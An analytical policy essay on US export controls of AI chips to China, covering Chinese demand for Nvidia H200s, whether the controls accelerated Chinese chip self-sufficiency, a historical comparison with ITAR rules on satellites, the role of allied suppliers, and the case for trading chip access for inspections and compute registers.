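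Chinese companies have shown how much they want American hardware. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

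American officials therefore have something that Chinese companies badly want, but the Chinese government, which would have to sign any agreement, is turning it down. Beijing may be willing to give up a lot for independence, or may think that looking indifferent will get it better terms. Either way, offering more H200s is unlikely to win many concessions from it at the moment. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped those sales. In doing so, Nvidia also gave up some of its own leverage, because it can no longer threaten to stop selling H200s to China and can only offer to resume.

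### Did the controls speed China up?

Some critics think export controls created the competitor they were meant to hold back. CSIS says that Beijing used the early controls to justify large investments in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads, and that controls can delay Chinese AI development but not decisively block it. One plausible mechanism is that Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips run their work on Huawei's, find the faults and report them. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could improve Huawei's software faster than its specifications suggest, though the process has only just begun. In an earlier example, India decided to build its own supercomputers after the United States refused to supply them in the 1980s.

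Others reply that China decided to make its own chips long before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan followed in 2015. On this view, the controls only made an existing policy harder to carry out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if the United States exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029.

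The same article says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with this only for chips made with Chinese HBM, which put Huawei's 2026 output at about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's. When chips using memory from all sources are counted, Huawei's output is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and a hundredfold increase would take it well past Nvidia.

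Both sides can claim Beijing's treatment of the H200. Its reluctance to import chips after Washington allowed the sales could show that self-sufficiency was the goal all along, or that the earlier bans taught it not to depend on American suppliers. Better data could help to separate the two:

- Dated investment plans from before October 2022, and from before the HBM controls of December 2024, would show how much of the later building China had already planned.
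- Chinese purchases of chips that Washington never restricted would serve as a comparison. If home-made products gained ground just as fast there, the controls probably added little.
- Order records from companies that were free to choose would show whether they went on buying Huawei's chips once Nvidia's were available. Beijing's import limits now hide this, though the tripled price of H200 servers suggests that many would switch back.

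Both accounts could be right, because the controls do different things. A ban on selling chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while a ban on selling memory and chip-making machines limits how many chips it can make for them. The evidence for 2026 looks most like the controls have sped up China's effort to make its own chips but slowed the results. If so, the American lead depends more on the memory and machine controls than on the chip controls, and the United States could relax the chip controls with less risk than the others.

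### Satellites without American parts

Commercial communications satellites show how buyers react to conditions over a longer period. In the mid-1990s two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese launch company find the causes, and critics feared that their advice would improve China's missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's rules back to the State Department's munitions list in the defence act for fiscal 1999. Exporters then needed approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer.

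Any foreign satellite containing one ITAR-controlled part came under the same rules, as Milbank's *ITAR Reform* explains, so foreign manufacturers had a reason to remove every American component. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites. Its market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. Chinese operators stopped ordering satellites that were subject to American rules. Customers in friendlier countries left too, mainly because they feared delays. Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, and Telesat Canada also chose Astrium.

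The American share of the market fell, though the figures vary with what people counted. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) quotes the Satellite Industry Association, while Breaking Defense gives a broader figure for space commerce. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) extends the count to 2013.

| Source | Market | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites | 83%, average before 1999 | 50% |
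| Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing | 63%, 1996 to 1998 | 41%, 2002 to 2005, then 69% in 2013 |
| Via Satellite | Satellite manufacturing | 61%, 2000 | 41%, 2005 |
| Breaking Defense | Space commerce | About 70% | Under 30%, 2008 |

American companies blamed ITAR. In a 2007 government study, they estimated that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, about 1 percent of the industry's revenue. That estimate may be biased because the companies disliked the rule, and the Space Foundation (2019), which ran its own survey in 2007, acknowledges that much of the earlier evidence was anecdotal.

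Hoffner thinks critics overstated the effect. The American share reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The comparison with the 1990s is also misleading, because the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch. Many of the satellites launched between 1996 and 1998 had been ordered years earlier, also under munitions rules. The steepest fall came during the dot-com collapse, which bankrupted several American satellite companies. The Space Review agrees that the downturn played a part and that many governments wanted their own satellite industries.

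The ITAR-free satellites didn't last either, and Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had dropped them by 2013. State Department investigators found that its best-selling model had contained American parts all along, because some American suppliers had neglected to get licences. In Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), analysts said some lost customers might never return, but the 2013 figure suggests that many did.

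China is the exception. When Congress relaxed the rules in 2014, it kept the ban on sales to China, which had by then developed its own satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. The chip market could divide in the same way, with Malaysian buyers returning to Nvidia once licensing became quicker and Chinese buyers staying away. Satellite customers had a good alternative from the start, since Astrium and Alcatel were already building comparable satellites in 1999. Nobody outside the American supply chain offers chips as good as Nvidia's, and at least until someone does, chip buyers will probably put up with more before they leave.

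### Who else has to agree

American companies design the leading AI chips but can't make them alone. Conditions on the chips' use hold only if the governments of the other main supplier countries apply similar ones, or at least don't let China buy what it lacks.

| Supplier | What it provides | What it would do for China |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | The most advanced chip manufacturing | About twice the transistor density that SMIC can manage |
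| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM | Relieve Huawei's tightest shortage |
| Netherlands | The only machines that print the most advanced chips | Let SMIC move beyond its present methods |
| Japan | Other chip-making machines and materials | Help SMIC and Chinese memory factories to expand |

South Korea's cooperation may matter most in the next two years. Epoch AI modelled a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, since the memory would cost over $40 billion. Huawei could get that much memory much more easily if Seoul allowed open sales.

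Taiwan shows that a government's agreement isn't enough either. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, and an examination of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies built up their HBM stockpile mostly by buying before the December 2024 controls, which is a reason for suppliers to agree privately before they announce anything.

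Selling China chip-making machines does more lasting damage than selling it chips, because a chip matters less as the world's stock grows, while a machine can keep making chips for many years. The Netherlands and Japan began requiring licences to export some of these machines in 2023. The United States can pressure them because its law covers some foreign goods that depend on American technology. But their companies lose Chinese sales while Nvidia gets much of the benefit. If one government decides the cost is too high, it could undo the others' work, much as France did by supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station.

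### Whether to spend it early

If American leverage is shrinking, it makes sense to use it soon to set up arrangements that will outlast it. A supplier could offer assured access now in return for inspection rights, a register of chips and rules for large training runs. Countries would get used to complying, their companies would invest on the assumption that the rules would stay, and inspectors would learn how to do the work. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because suppliers threatened to withhold nuclear goods, and all three are still members half a century later.

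The timetable also favours starting soon. Ansari cites an estimate that if engineers began work on computation meters now, enough metered chips would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions, Huawei would already be making more than 12 million H100-equivalents a year. Inspections, ownership checks and registers could be ready much sooner, so an early agreement would have to rely on those and add the meters later.

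But an early agreement needs willing partners. Beijing is leaving 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, whereas Malaysia and the Gulf states want chips now and have no comparable source. Washington could probably get more from them this year than in 2030. An agreement with them might also make it harder for China to describe inspection as something only an enemy would demand.

Agreements rarely survive on habit alone. North Korea accepted inspectors and then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the suppliers could do little to stop it. A country that had already received its chips would have less reason each year to put up with foreign inspectors. Its government might change, or it might find a supplier that did not require inspections, and the other members of the agreement might then overlook late reports to keep it from leaving. Firmer guarantees of future chips would also weaken the supplier's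 threat to withhold them.

Members would therefore need to control something that a state would lose by leaving. The next generation of chips would meet that need as long as computing grows quickly and nobody else makes equally good ones. In the example, if the world's computing grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, a state that left and got no more chips would have 38 percent of its former share after one year. If computing grew by a factor of 1.5, the state would have 63 percent, and leaving would be easier to justify at home.
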